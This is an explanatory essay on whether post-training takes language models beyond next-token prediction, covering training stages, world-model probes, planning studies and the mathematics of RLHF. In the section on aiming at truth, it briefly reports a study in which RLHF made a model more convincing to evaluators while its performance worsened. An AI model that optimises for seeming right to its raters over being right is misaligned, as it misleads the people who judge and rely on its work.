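# Whether post-training takes language models beyond next-token prediction

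## Next-token prediction, post-training and what "beyond" could mean

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and produces more of it, one small piece at a time. Developers build these models in two phases. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of existing writing, and the result is a base model. During post-training, developers adjust the same network further, using example answers, human preferences, written principles and solutions that a program can check. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products of both phases. Researchers disagree about how much post-training changes the model. Some hold that the finished product still only predicts text, while others think prediction describes how the model started but little of what it became.

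Two magazine pieces brought the disagreement to general readers. In June 2025, Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic, under the title "What Happens When People Don't Understand How AI Works", that language models write by making "statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". Kelsey Piper replied in 2026 in The Argument, under the title "When 'technically true' becomes 'actually misleading'". She argued that Harper's account fits base models but not the products people use. She installed GPT-2, a small base model from 2019, on her laptop and typed "who was the president in 1880". Instead of answering, GPT-2 continued the sentence with an invented president who resigned under fire. When she added "answer in iambic pentameter", it produced prose about a Mrs. Taylor and her letters, whereas a current chatbot attempts the poem. Piper concluded that almost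 all the intelligent behaviour people see in AI comes from work done after the next-token predictor is built. A reader commented that language models are next-token predictors at every stage, that fine-tuning merely "shifts the distribution of predictions", and that nearly all the information is already in the base model.

Piper's comparison of GPT-2 with Claude in The Argument changes several things at once. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and she says herself that it is a weak predictor, so the gap between the two reflects size and data as well as post-training. Claude Code, which she was using to edit a video game, can also open files and run programs. Tools alone can make a large difference. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) cites a model connected to genomics databases that scored 0.83 on a test where models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The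 reader's reply is also incomplete, because a "shift" in a distribution can be slight, or it can turn a model that almost never solves a problem into one that almost always does. Telling which has happened requires some detail about what the model predicts and what training changes.

### Tokens, sampling and the loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To generate text, a program picks one token using those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. The program may always pick the most likely token or draw one at random. A setting called temperature makes the probabilities more or less even before the draw. A single reply is therefore one sample from a distribution, and other samples from the same model can be duller or stranger.

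The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it, as RLHF Book's *Course Prereqs* sets out. For three tokens:

P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

In pretraining, a model learns to predict each token in existing text from the tokens before it. For the text "The cat sat on the mat", it learns to predict "cat" from "The", then "sat" from "The cat", and so on. Its loss on each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This cross-entropy loss is zero when p is 1 and rises steeply as p approaches zero.

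Suppose a language model has only three possible next words after "The cat", and gives "sat" a probability of 0.5, "slept" 0.4 and "sang" 0.1. If the training text continues with "sat", the loss is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). The loss is 0.92 for "slept" and 2.30 for "sang". If the training texts continue in the same proportions as the model's probabilities, the average loss is 0.94, the lowest that any set of probabilities can achieve. A model that gave "sat" 0.98 and the other two words 0.01 each would average 2.31, even though "sat" is the most common continuation. Pretraining therefore teaches a model to match how often each continuation occurs, including mistakes and falsehoods, rather than to name the most likely word.

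### From base model to assistant

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes its whole training recipe, which few developers do, and its Olmo 3 models show the usual order of training stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and worked reasoning, then a stage on long documents. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) follows, on about 2.27 million example responses that other models wrote. A preference stage then uses 200,000 pairs of responses, one better and one worse. Reinforcement learning comes last, on about 105,000 prompts. The model writes its own responses, and a program compares mathematical answers with a reference or runs code against tests. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), although a second language model scores open-ended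 chat. For the 32-billion-parameter model, base training took about 47 days and post-training about nine. Ai2 later ran the reinforcement learning for another 21 days, on fewer chips, to make Olmo 3.1, according to its *Olmo 3* announcement.

Olmo 3's training doesn't use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or constitutional training, which other developers use. In RLHF, people compare responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to score well with the reward model. Olmo 3's preference pairs come from a strong model and a weak one, with no human judges. In constitutional training, written principles guide the feedback or supply text for the model to learn from.

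The scores that Ettinger and colleagues report for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model do not all move together:

| Test | After SFT | After preference stage | After reinforcement learning | After the longer run (3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU (exam questions, 57 subjects) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
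| PopQA (recall of facts) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |

Mathematics and instruction-following improved a good deal, while factual recall ended slightly lower than it began. These results give some support to the reader in Piper's comment section about the *information* a model has, but much less about what the model can do with it.

One of the largest jumps came earlier, though, in midtraining, which raised the base model's average on mathematics tests from 48.4 to 69.7. Midtraining is plain next-token prediction on better-chosen text. Some of that text was instructions and reasoning traces of the sort used in post-training. In a comparison on an intermediate mix, with the same total number of tokens, including such material raised the mathematics average from 43.1 to 48.7. So a modern base model is no longer just a predictor of web pages, and a big gain in ability is not by itself evidence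 of a new kind of training.

### Output, objective and computation

"Next-token prediction" can refer to the form of a model's output, its training objective, or the computation inside it. Much of the public argument switches between these meanings.

Post-training does not change the form of a model's output. A reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate steps before it answers, runs the same token-by-token loop as GPT-2. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) makes this point and attributes the written steps to training that rewards them. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) goes further and treats "reasoning" as an advanced feature of token completion that does not set a model fundamentally apart. This is correct as a description of the loop, but very little follows from it, because the product formula above holds for any probability distribution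 over texts. A system that wrote only valid proofs and one that wrote only gossip could both produce their text one token at a time.

Some stages of post-training change the training objective. SFT keeps the loss −log p but changes the text, so the model learns to predict exemplary answers instead of web pages. Reinforcement learning drops that loss. The model writes a complete response, a scorer grades it, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more likely. No existing text determines which token should have come next. McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, compares two chess programs that both produce one move at a time. Only the first makes predictions. It has studied grandmaster games and names the move a grandmaster would probably play. The other has learned from games it explored itself and picks the move most likely to win.

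The three-word example shows how far the two objectives can diverge. If a scorer gives one point for "slept" and nothing for the other words, the model that matched its training texts earns 0.4 points on average. Raising the probability of "slept" to 0.98 increases the average score to 0.98, but it also increases the prediction loss from 0.94 to 2.77.

In practice, RLHF combines several objectives. Dalvi (2025), in *LLMs Do Not Predict the Next Word*, breaks an early version of the RLHF objective into a reward for the whole response, a KL penalty (a cost for drifting from the fine-tuned model's probabilities) and some ordinary next-token prediction on pretraining text. Only the reward is unrelated to prediction. Ettinger and colleagues left the KL penalty out of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, which leaves less to keep the model close to likely text. They also found a case where the objective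 mattered more than the text. Further SFT on responses from Qwen3 32B, another developer's model, made Olmo 3 worse, but preference training that paired Qwen3 32B responses with poorer ones from a much smaller model made it better.

Knowing the loop and the loss doesn't settle what the model's computation is like. *Predictive Minds* (2023) observes that a trained model is a different object from the process that trained it and need not share its objective. Scott Alexander made the same point to Piper's commenters in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He argues that evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing arithmetic isn't thinking about either. His most useful example is guessing where the next line break falls on a page, which is literally a prediction task. Researchers at Anthropic found that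 Claude tracks its position in the line along helical curves in a six-dimensional space, which it rotates to compare quantities. Nobody would have guessed this mechanism from the loss function. The analogy with evolution shows that we can't infer a model's mechanism from its training history. It doesn't show what the mechanism is, so Alexander's further suggestion that it amounts to "good, normal thinking" needs its own evidence.

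The word "next" is a little misleading. In pretraining, the computation on each token feeds into the prediction of every later token in the passage, as boristhebrave points out in *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term*. Training can therefore favour internal structure that helps with predictions many tokens later.

On the other side, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argues that understanding these models should start from the task they were trained on, because that task influences their behaviour. A reader of boristhebrave made a similar point in plainer terms: model skills are "spiky", strong where training data is plentiful, because prediction makes up so much of their training. Both claims are compatible with Alexander's, since training on prediction may explain where a model fails without explaining how it succeeds.

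*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) sorts the arguments against attributing minds to language models, several of which start from training. One kind is that prediction already explains the output, so talk of beliefs is superfluous. Another is that learning to predict words is the wrong kind of history to produce understanding. If such an argument relies on the premise that training consists only of next-token prediction, that premise is false for models trained with RLHF or RLVR, though a revised version of the argument may survive.

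### Five senses of "beyond"

Whether post-training takes models beyond next-token prediction depends on which of five claims is meant, and evidence for one claim often doesn't support the others.

A different objective is the easiest to establish, since the training code settles it. RLHF and RLVR qualify. SFT does not.

Showing that post-training changes the distribution of responses requires comparing probabilities before and after it. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared the base models Llama 2 and OLMo with RLHF versions of each on nine collections of text. The RLHF models were worse at predicting every kind of text, including the assistant-style conversations that most resemble their own training. They remained worse after the researchers fine-tuned both kinds of model on the text being predicted. When generating its own text, an RLHF model gave its top token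 an average probability of nearly 0.9, against well under 0.7 for a base model. When the researchers drew 100 continuations from RLHF models for each of 80 prompts, the most common ten-word string for a prompt appeared in about 60 of the 100. These results show a large shift in the distribution. The models are old and none went through RLVR, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training changes only a model's style and leaves a general text predictor intact. They also fit a narrowing of the base model's range at least as well as they fit the addition of something new. The hidden states of base models were better at predicting RLHF models' text than the hidden states of RLHF models were at predicting base models' text.

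It is harder to show that training adds new abilities, because a base model gives every token some probability above zero and so could already write anything, including a proof nobody has found. The claim is testable only if the number of attempts is limited. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model succeeds on a problem 2% of the time. One attempt will probably fail, but 100 independent attempts have an 87% chance of including at least one success. If training raises the single-attempt rate to 60%, the model will seem to the user to have learned to solve the problem, although its pass@100 has only risen from 87% to nearly 100%. This is called sharpening, which means that training has moved probability onto responses the model already favoured, without adding new ones. Evidence for a new ability would be problems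 that the trained model solves and the base model misses even at a very large k, provided the base model understood the format and nobody counted lucky guesses as solutions.

Better organised knowledge is the vaguest of the five, so it needs defining. Surface prediction means choosing a continuation because similar wording was common in training, without representing what the text is about. Structured comprehension means having internal representations of entities and relations that cause the model's behaviour and survive changes of wording. A model that completes "Nine plus nine makes" with "eighteen" might be doing either, since the phrase is common enough to memorise. To help tell them apart, researchers could test the model on large sums that appear in no training text, or alter its suspected internal representation of a number and check whether the answer changes to match.

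Two further terms concern knowledge across subjects. Transfer is improvement in one subject caused by training in another, such as better answers on contract law after training only on mathematics. To show it, an experimenter has to keep law out of the post-training data and rule out other explanations, such as the model having learned to finish its answers in the form the grader expects. Integration is the joint use of knowledge or methods from several subjects on a task that can't be solved with any one of them alone. For example, dating a seventeenth-century sea battle from the tides in a captain's log requires both tidal physics and knowledge of which calendar the captain used. A high average over separate physics and history exams does not show integration. For all of these properties, the evidence has to be a difference between the post-trained model and the base model, because the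 base model may already have had the property.

The last claim is that a post-trained model aims at truth or success instead of likely text. This can be tested where the likely text is false, such as a popular misconception that most web pages repeat. A pure predictor should repeat the misconception in proportion to how often it appears in the training text. A model that corrects it might be aiming at truth, but it might also be imitating the careful writers in its SFT examples, or producing what its raters tended to approve. Dalvi cites an experiment on question answering and programming in which RLHF made a model's output more convincing to evaluators while its performance got worse. Piper describes chatbots as machines for finding the response that earns the highest approval from their creators, which is closer to that result than to an aim at truth. RLVR ties the reward to a checked answer,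 which removes the human rater but only covers questions that a program can mark. To show that a model aims at truth more generally, a researcher would need tasks that a program can't mark, where the familiar answer, the pleasing answer and the correct answer all differ.

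## What models learn from predicting text alone

Judging what post-training adds requires knowing what a model can learn from prediction alone. Word statistics are enough to predict the next token in much ordinary text, but some continuations depend on facts that the preceding tokens never state.

In the board game Othello, two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board, and every move must trap at least one opposing disc, which then changes colour. Suppose the players choose at random among the legal moves, and a model has to predict the next move from a list of the earlier ones. At a point where 50 squares are empty and 10 of them are legal, a model that tracks only which squares are empty spreads its probability evenly over all 50, for an average loss of 3.91. A model that identifies the 10 legal squares has an average loss of 2.30. Which squares are legal depends on the colours of the discs,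 which the list does not include. To reach the lower loss, the model has to work out the colours in some form or memorise a great many games.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, give a mathematical version of this idea. They suppose that hidden concepts, such as a topic or a sentiment, generate both the context and the next token. With c for a combination of concepts, x for the context and y for the next token:

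P(y | x) = Σ P(y | c) × P(c | x)

The sum runs over every combination of concepts, so good prediction depends on how probable each combination is, given the context. Liu and colleagues prove that an ideal predictor's internal representation is approximately a linear function of the logarithms of those probabilities. Their main conditions are that the text nearly determines the concepts and that the vocabulary is varied enough. But the result depends heavily on the formula's assumption that context affects the next token only through the concepts. This excludes prediction from surface patterns, unless something as shallow as the last three words can count as a concept. Experiments are needed to show whether real training finds anything deeper.

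### A board inside a move predictor

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) ran the Othello case as an experiment in *Emergent World Representations*. They trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each playable square, and it received no information about the rules or the shape of the board. On new games, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained copy. To check for memorisation, they trained another network on data that left out every game with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree. That network's error rate was still only 0.02%.

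Li and colleagues then looked for the board inside the network using probes, which are small classifiers trained to read some fact off another network's internal activity. Their probes recovered whether each square was empty, black or white with an error of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for similar probes on an untrained network. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the network might not use it. To test whether it does, they edited the activity until the probe's output changed for one square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. The edits worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach, which the network can't have memorised.

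Later work found the representation simpler than it first looked. According to *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Othello-GPT encodes each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player whose turn it is, and a linear probe using those labels can read the board. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that linear probes also separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, capturing no discs, and moving out of turn.

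*MetaOthello* (2026) defines a world model as an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state of whatever process generated the data. Othello-GPT has a world model in this sense without any post-training. However, a network can meet this definition and still have large gaps in its representation of the world. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested 24 chess-playing sequence models against five programs that choose moves to provoke an illegal reply. In ordinary games, even the models trained on little data had picked legal moves about 95% of the time. But against most of the models, at least one of the programs succeeded almost every time.

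A network can also predict well from the wrong structure. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a network that predicted planetary orbits accurately produced forces that fitted a nonsensical law instead of Newton's. The same researchers found that Othello networks, given a small amount of new information, generalised more according to which moves were legal next than according to the board. That makes sense, since two boards that allow the same moves are interchangeable for predicting the next move. Training on prediction can produce representations that cause behaviour, which is the harder half of structured comprehension to demonstrate, but those representations mainly capture the distinctions needed for prediction.

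### Coherence over longer stretches

Othello-GPT only had to get one move right at a time, but language models stay coherent over whole paragraphs. It isn't obvious that training them to predict one token at a time should achieve this. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves that it does under certain conditions.

Suppose a program receives the beginning of a real document and then k more tokens, and must tell whether those tokens come from the same document or from the model. By the theorem, for any k and any limit on the program's size, minimising ordinary next-token loss yields a network whose output the program can hardly distinguish from the real text. The network's size grows only polynomially with k and the program's size, and does not depend on the document's length.

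The proof turns a successful checking program into a better predictor. Suppose some program can tell the model's text from real text with an advantage of a over guessing. Lowering the probability of every k-token continuation that the program flags would then reduce the model's average loss per token by at least a²/4k, and a slightly larger network could make this correction. So if training a slightly larger network barely lowers the loss, no program of that size can have much of an advantage. The proof doesn't require anyone to build the checking program.

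The theorem applies to recurrent networks, which carry information forward in a working memory, and not to the transformers behind current chatbots. It also makes the strong assumption that training finds the lowest loss a network of a given size can reach. Although the network stays fairly small, the bound on its running time grows exponentially with the square of k. For a window of ten tokens, even with the unstated constants set to one, the bound is over 10⁴⁰ times the running time of the checking program. Real networks may need far less time, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

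An example from Cao and Vempala shows why computing time matters. An author can easily write a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are" by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A model that writes from left to right has to factor the product before it can continue, which becomes impractical once the numbers are large enough. The theorem also guarantees resemblance to the training text, including its mistakes, so it doesn't show that prediction leads to truth. Still, it removes one argument for crediting post-training, because it shows that long-range coherence doesn't by itself require a long-range objective.

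### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread that Claude 3.5 Haiku had prepared for a word several tokens before writing it. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features (patterns of internal activity that respond to one recognisable thing) for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, though the researchers had expected the model to settle on a rhyme only when it reached the last word. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and in 70% of cases the line ended with the injected word. They found such planning features in only about half of the poems they examined, though their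 tools may have missed some.

Anthropic had already post-trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the experiment doesn't show which stage of training produced the planning. Researchers need models whose base versions are public to find out.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, including base and instruction-tuned versions. They measured the average difference in internal activity between lines ending in one rhyme sound and lines ending in another, then added that difference to the model's activity at the last word of a couplet's first line. Most models then rhymed with the new sound about as reliably as they normally rhymed. They also tested whether the earlier words of the second line prepared for its ending. They removed the first line and the final word, then had the model fill in the missing word with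 no sign that a rhyme was wanted. All the models, including the base versions, produced the original rhyme sound more often than chance.

Instruction-tuned versions generally rhymed better and scored higher on the planning measures. Some of that gain may come from tuned models treating the prompt as a request for a rhyme, since planning scores were higher when models rhymed more successfully.

Other researchers found less planning in small models. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. It answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", with no sign of having chosen "habit" before the last moment. The findings differ partly because the studies counted different things as a plan. Nainani and colleagues looked for one particular future word, while Maar and colleagues mostly looked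 for a rhyme sound. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer models towards "night" instead of "light", the effect was much weaker, especially in the smaller of their two models. Small models probably keep track of the rhyme sound and choose the word late.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) reached a similar conclusion about instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Steering changed the rhyme, but the new line didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the old line had.

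Direct comparisons of base and tuned models on other tasks have given mixed results. Nainani and colleagues studied Gemma-2-2B on short programming problems. Both the base and tuned models planned, but the base model did worse on the problems that involved planning. They concluded that tuning refines planning but doesn't create it. However, they had selected problems that the tuned model solved, which put the base model at a disadvantage.

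Hanna and Ameisen tested models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model must anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". Base models were slightly better at this than tuned models. Tuned models were much better at choosing between "is" and "are" when the choice depended on a small subtraction, which Hanna and Ameisen attributed to the mathematics in the tuning data. Short-range planning therefore appears before post-training, at least in current base models, though these may already have been trained on the kind of text used in post-training, as Olmo 3's midtraining showed.

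### What the training objective leaves open

These experiments are relevant to whether we can infer a model's mechanism from its objective, an inference that Alexander challenged with a comparison to evolution. The full argument in Astral Codex Ten adds a second level, learning within a lifetime. According to a theory called predictive coding, the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensation, and Alexander treats that as the counterpart of next-token prediction. Evolution then corresponds to the AI companies that choose the training method. If learning by prediction ruled out understanding, people wouldn't understand anything either. This analogy is closer than the one with reproduction, which Alexander admits mixes up the two levels, but it depends on predictive coding being broadly right about the brain.

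Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, draw on a different dispute in biology. On the gene's-eye view of evolution, natural selection acts only on genes. Critics replied that this leaves out too much, because organisms live, die and reproduce, and their organisation affects which genes survive. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber compare tokens to genes. A model builds text one token at a time, but describing that process doesn't explain how the text is organised. Suppose one model learns to answer questions about baseball and another learns to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain why only the second can tell someone how to whisk an egg.

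Grzankowski and colleagues also make an argument about function, and this one does depend on post-training. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers redesigned it for children. WD-40 is still a water displacer, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because its makers never reworked it for that purpose. Developers use fine-tuning and RLHF to rework language models to answer questions, so Grzankowski and colleagues argue that the models' function has changed, as Play-Doh's did. This is a reasonable account of what the models are for, but a product's function can change with very little change in what the product can do.

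Like the comparison with evolution, these arguments show only that being trained to predict doesn't rule out understanding. A model that predicts each word from the previous two has the same objective, and nobody credits it with understanding. The edits to Othello-GPT are therefore stronger evidence than either analogy. Even the "association networks among tokens" described by Grzankowski and colleagues, who expressly set aside whether models grasp meaning, could be surface prediction on a very large scale.

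### A shortcut in next-token training

There is also evidence that prediction can teach the wrong thing. Critics often complain that errors accumulate. With a 1% chance of a mistake at each token, a 200-token answer has a more than 86% chance of containing at least one. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, consider this the lesser problem, because a model that predicts each step well could still recover by checking its work and backtracking. They argue that on some tasks, training never produces a good predictor.

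Their example is a puzzle on a star-shaped graph. Several arms lead from a central starting point, and one of them ends at the goal. The model receives the start, the goal and a list of all the links, and must write out the path from start to goal. The only decision is which arm to take first. Working backwards from the goal makes this easy, since only one link leads back at each step.

In ordinary next-token training, the model is given the correct earlier tokens whenever it predicts the next one, a practice called teacher forcing. It can therefore predict any later point on the path just by looking up the link that starts at the previous point. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model has learned the cheat, the later steps teach it nothing more about how to choose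 an arm. It has to learn the first step in isolation, fails, and memorises the training examples. On a new graph, it picks an arm at random and follows it to the end without error. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) confirmed that accuracy stays at chance level on graphs of several sizes.

This is consistent with the theorem about long-range coherence, which assumes that training reaches the minimum next-token loss. On the star graph, training gets stuck above that minimum. A model that guesses among five arms has a loss of 1.61 on the first step, where a loss of zero is possible.

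Later work supports that diagnosis, but not every remedy works reliably. Bachmann and Nagarajan tried hiding the correct earlier tokens during training, so that the model had to predict the whole path from the puzzle alone. This helped in some settings, but *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) points out that it didn't work consistently. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that models learn small star graphs when trained to predict several future tokens at once. It also describes a similar puzzle on branching trees, where earlier answer tokens provide no clues to later ones. On that puzzle, models begin to learn planning with ordinary next-token training, though they still do better with multi-token training.

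*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that multi-token methods failed on some star graphs and made next-token predictions worse. Models trained to predict both the next token and their own next internal state solved every graph tested. These results all come from networks trained on the puzzles themselves, so they show a weakness in the training method but don't establish a limit on what a large pretrained model can do.

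Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing may weaken the pressure to plan in ordinary language too. If a model fails to anticipate "accountant" and favours "a", the training text supplies "an" anyway, so the mistake affects only that token. In reinforcement learning the model continues from its own words, so a bad choice can spoil everything after it. Hanna and Ameisen expect this to put more pressure on models to plan. Their comparison of base and tuned models can't test the idea, because it doesn't separate reinforcement learning from the rest of post-training.

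## Training on human preferences

RLHF trains a model with a score for the whole response instead of a correct next token. For most requests, nobody knows how to write a rule that would compute this score. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* explains that human comparisons are used because many goals are hard to define exactly but easy to judge. For example, people can pick the better of two backflips without being able to define a good one.

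### From comparisons to a reward

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) followed the usual steps to train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts. They began with SFT on posts paired with summaries. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 comparisons from an earlier project, in which annotators had chosen the better of two summaries of a post. The reward model was a copy of the base model altered to return one number for a whole response instead of a probability for each possible next token.

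The annotators had made choices, not given scores. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, connects the two:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, and r is the reward model's score. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding five points to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities. Training reduces −log P for the choices that annotators made. This is the cross-entropy loss from pretraining, applied to two responses instead of a whole vocabulary. The reward model is therefore also a predictor, but it predicts human judgements rather than the next token.

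*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) points out that this step assumes people's choices follow a hidden reward function, which a neural network can approximate. But annotators don't share a single function. In two early RLHF projects, they agreed with one another on only 68% and 72% of comparisons, according to *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022).

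Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model against the reward model, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). If reward were the only objective, the best policy would be to give the single highest-scoring response every time. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would hold even with a perfect reward model and unlimited exploration. Researchers have seen milder versions of this collapse onto one response in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation, where models trained only for reward became repetitive and less fluent.

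### The best policy under a KL penalty

The KL penalty makes it costly to abandon the model's earlier range of responses. Write π for the policy in training and π_ref for a frozen reference model, usually the model after SFT. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Both sums run over all possible responses. The first is the average reward, and the second is the KL divergence of π from π_ref. A larger β penalizes moving away from the reference model more heavily.

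The best policy has an exact formula, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves in a few lines. Since r equals β log exp(r/β), both sums fit into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]

The expression in round brackets would be a probability distribution over responses if it added up to one. Dividing it by its total, Z(x), gives

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

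Substituting π* gives J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π = π*, so π* is the best policy.

As an example, suppose someone asks whether a sprouted potato is safe to eat, and the reference model has only three possible answers:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
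|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it's fine." | 0.70 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| "No, throw it away." | 0.25 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| "Yes, if it's firm and you cut out the sprouts and green parts." | 0.05 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.52 |

At β = 1, the formula multiplies the three reference probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, then divides the results by their sum, 1.75. The objective J is 0.56 at this optimum, compared with 0.35 for the unchanged reference model. Always giving the third answer would receive the full reward of 2 but a penalty of 3, for a total of −1.

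An answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. Language models don't assign exact zeros, but a very rare answer can remain very rare after training. If a fourth answer had a reference probability of one in a trillion and a reward of 2, its probability at β = 1 would rise to about four in a trillion. In practice, a response also has to be sampled before the reward model can score it.

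How far the optimum moves depends heavily on β. Together, the two formulas imply that the odds between two answers under π* are their odds under the reference model multiplied by the 1/β power of the odds that people prefer the first to the second. Kirk and colleagues used a β of 0.05, which makes that power 20. If the reward model's scores are not rescaled, the odds of an answer that people prefer only 55% of the time over its rival rise by a factor of 55. With the same β in the potato example, the first two answers together would appear about once in a hundred million replies.

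*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every answer the reference model can give keeps some probability under the penalty, and treats this as a guarantee against collapse. The proof is correct, but the guarantee is weak because that probability could be tiny, such as one in a hundred million.

### The same optimum, one token at a time

The formula for π* applies to whole responses, while a language model produces tokens. Adding up π* over every response that begins in a given way gives the rule for a single token:

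π*(next token | text so far) = π_ref(next token | text so far) × A(text so far + next token) / A(text so far)

Here A is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's possible completions from that point, weighted by their probabilities. Each token becomes more or less likely depending on how well the responses it could lead to would score.

Two of the three potato answers begin with "Yes", and the reference model starts with "Yes" 75% of the time. At β = 1, the optimum lowers this to 61% because most replies that start with "Yes" are the careless answer, although the careful answer, which is the best one, also starts that way. After "Yes", the chance of continuing with the careful answer rises from 7% to 35%. At β = 0.5, the probability of "Yes" is 65%, because a smaller β gives the best completions more weight in the average.

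The reader who told Piper that fine-tuning only "shifts the distribution of predictions" was therefore right about the mathematics. RLHF multiplies existing probabilities by new factors, and the output is still a probability for each token. But training changes what the probabilities mean. The reference model's 75% was an estimate of how often replies in its training text would open with "Yes". The new 61% combines that estimate with how highly the reward model is likely to score replies with each opening, so it is no longer a forecast of what anyone would write.

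*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result for β = 1. It shows that any distribution over whole responses has an exact token-by-token equivalent, in which each token's score includes a value for everything that could come after it. Writing one token at a time therefore doesn't prevent a model from taking the whole response into account.

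Finding those values is much harder. LLaMA's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token continuations. A network has to estimate the average over all of them from the text so far. Blondel and colleagues bound the effect of errors in these estimates, but the bound is loose. An error of 0.01 in each token's score could allow a KL divergence of 10 over a 500-token response. Their experiments used tiny synthetic models, for which they could enumerate every response, and tested supervised learning instead of RLHF. The theorem establishes what a perfectly trained model would compute, but not how close real models come to computing it.

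### Preference training as Bayesian inference

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula for π* as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) serves as the evidence, and π* is the posterior. RLHF then amounts to updating the reference model on the assumption that its responses should score well.

This works like an editor who reviews every reply the reference model writes. With β = 1, the editor always accepts the careful potato answer, accepts "No, throw it away" 37% of the time, and accepts the careless answer 14% of the time. The accepted replies then follow exactly the proportions in the table, 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. Under a strict ban on swearing, the editor rejects every reply that contains a swear word and accepts the rest, so the clean replies keep their relative frequencies.

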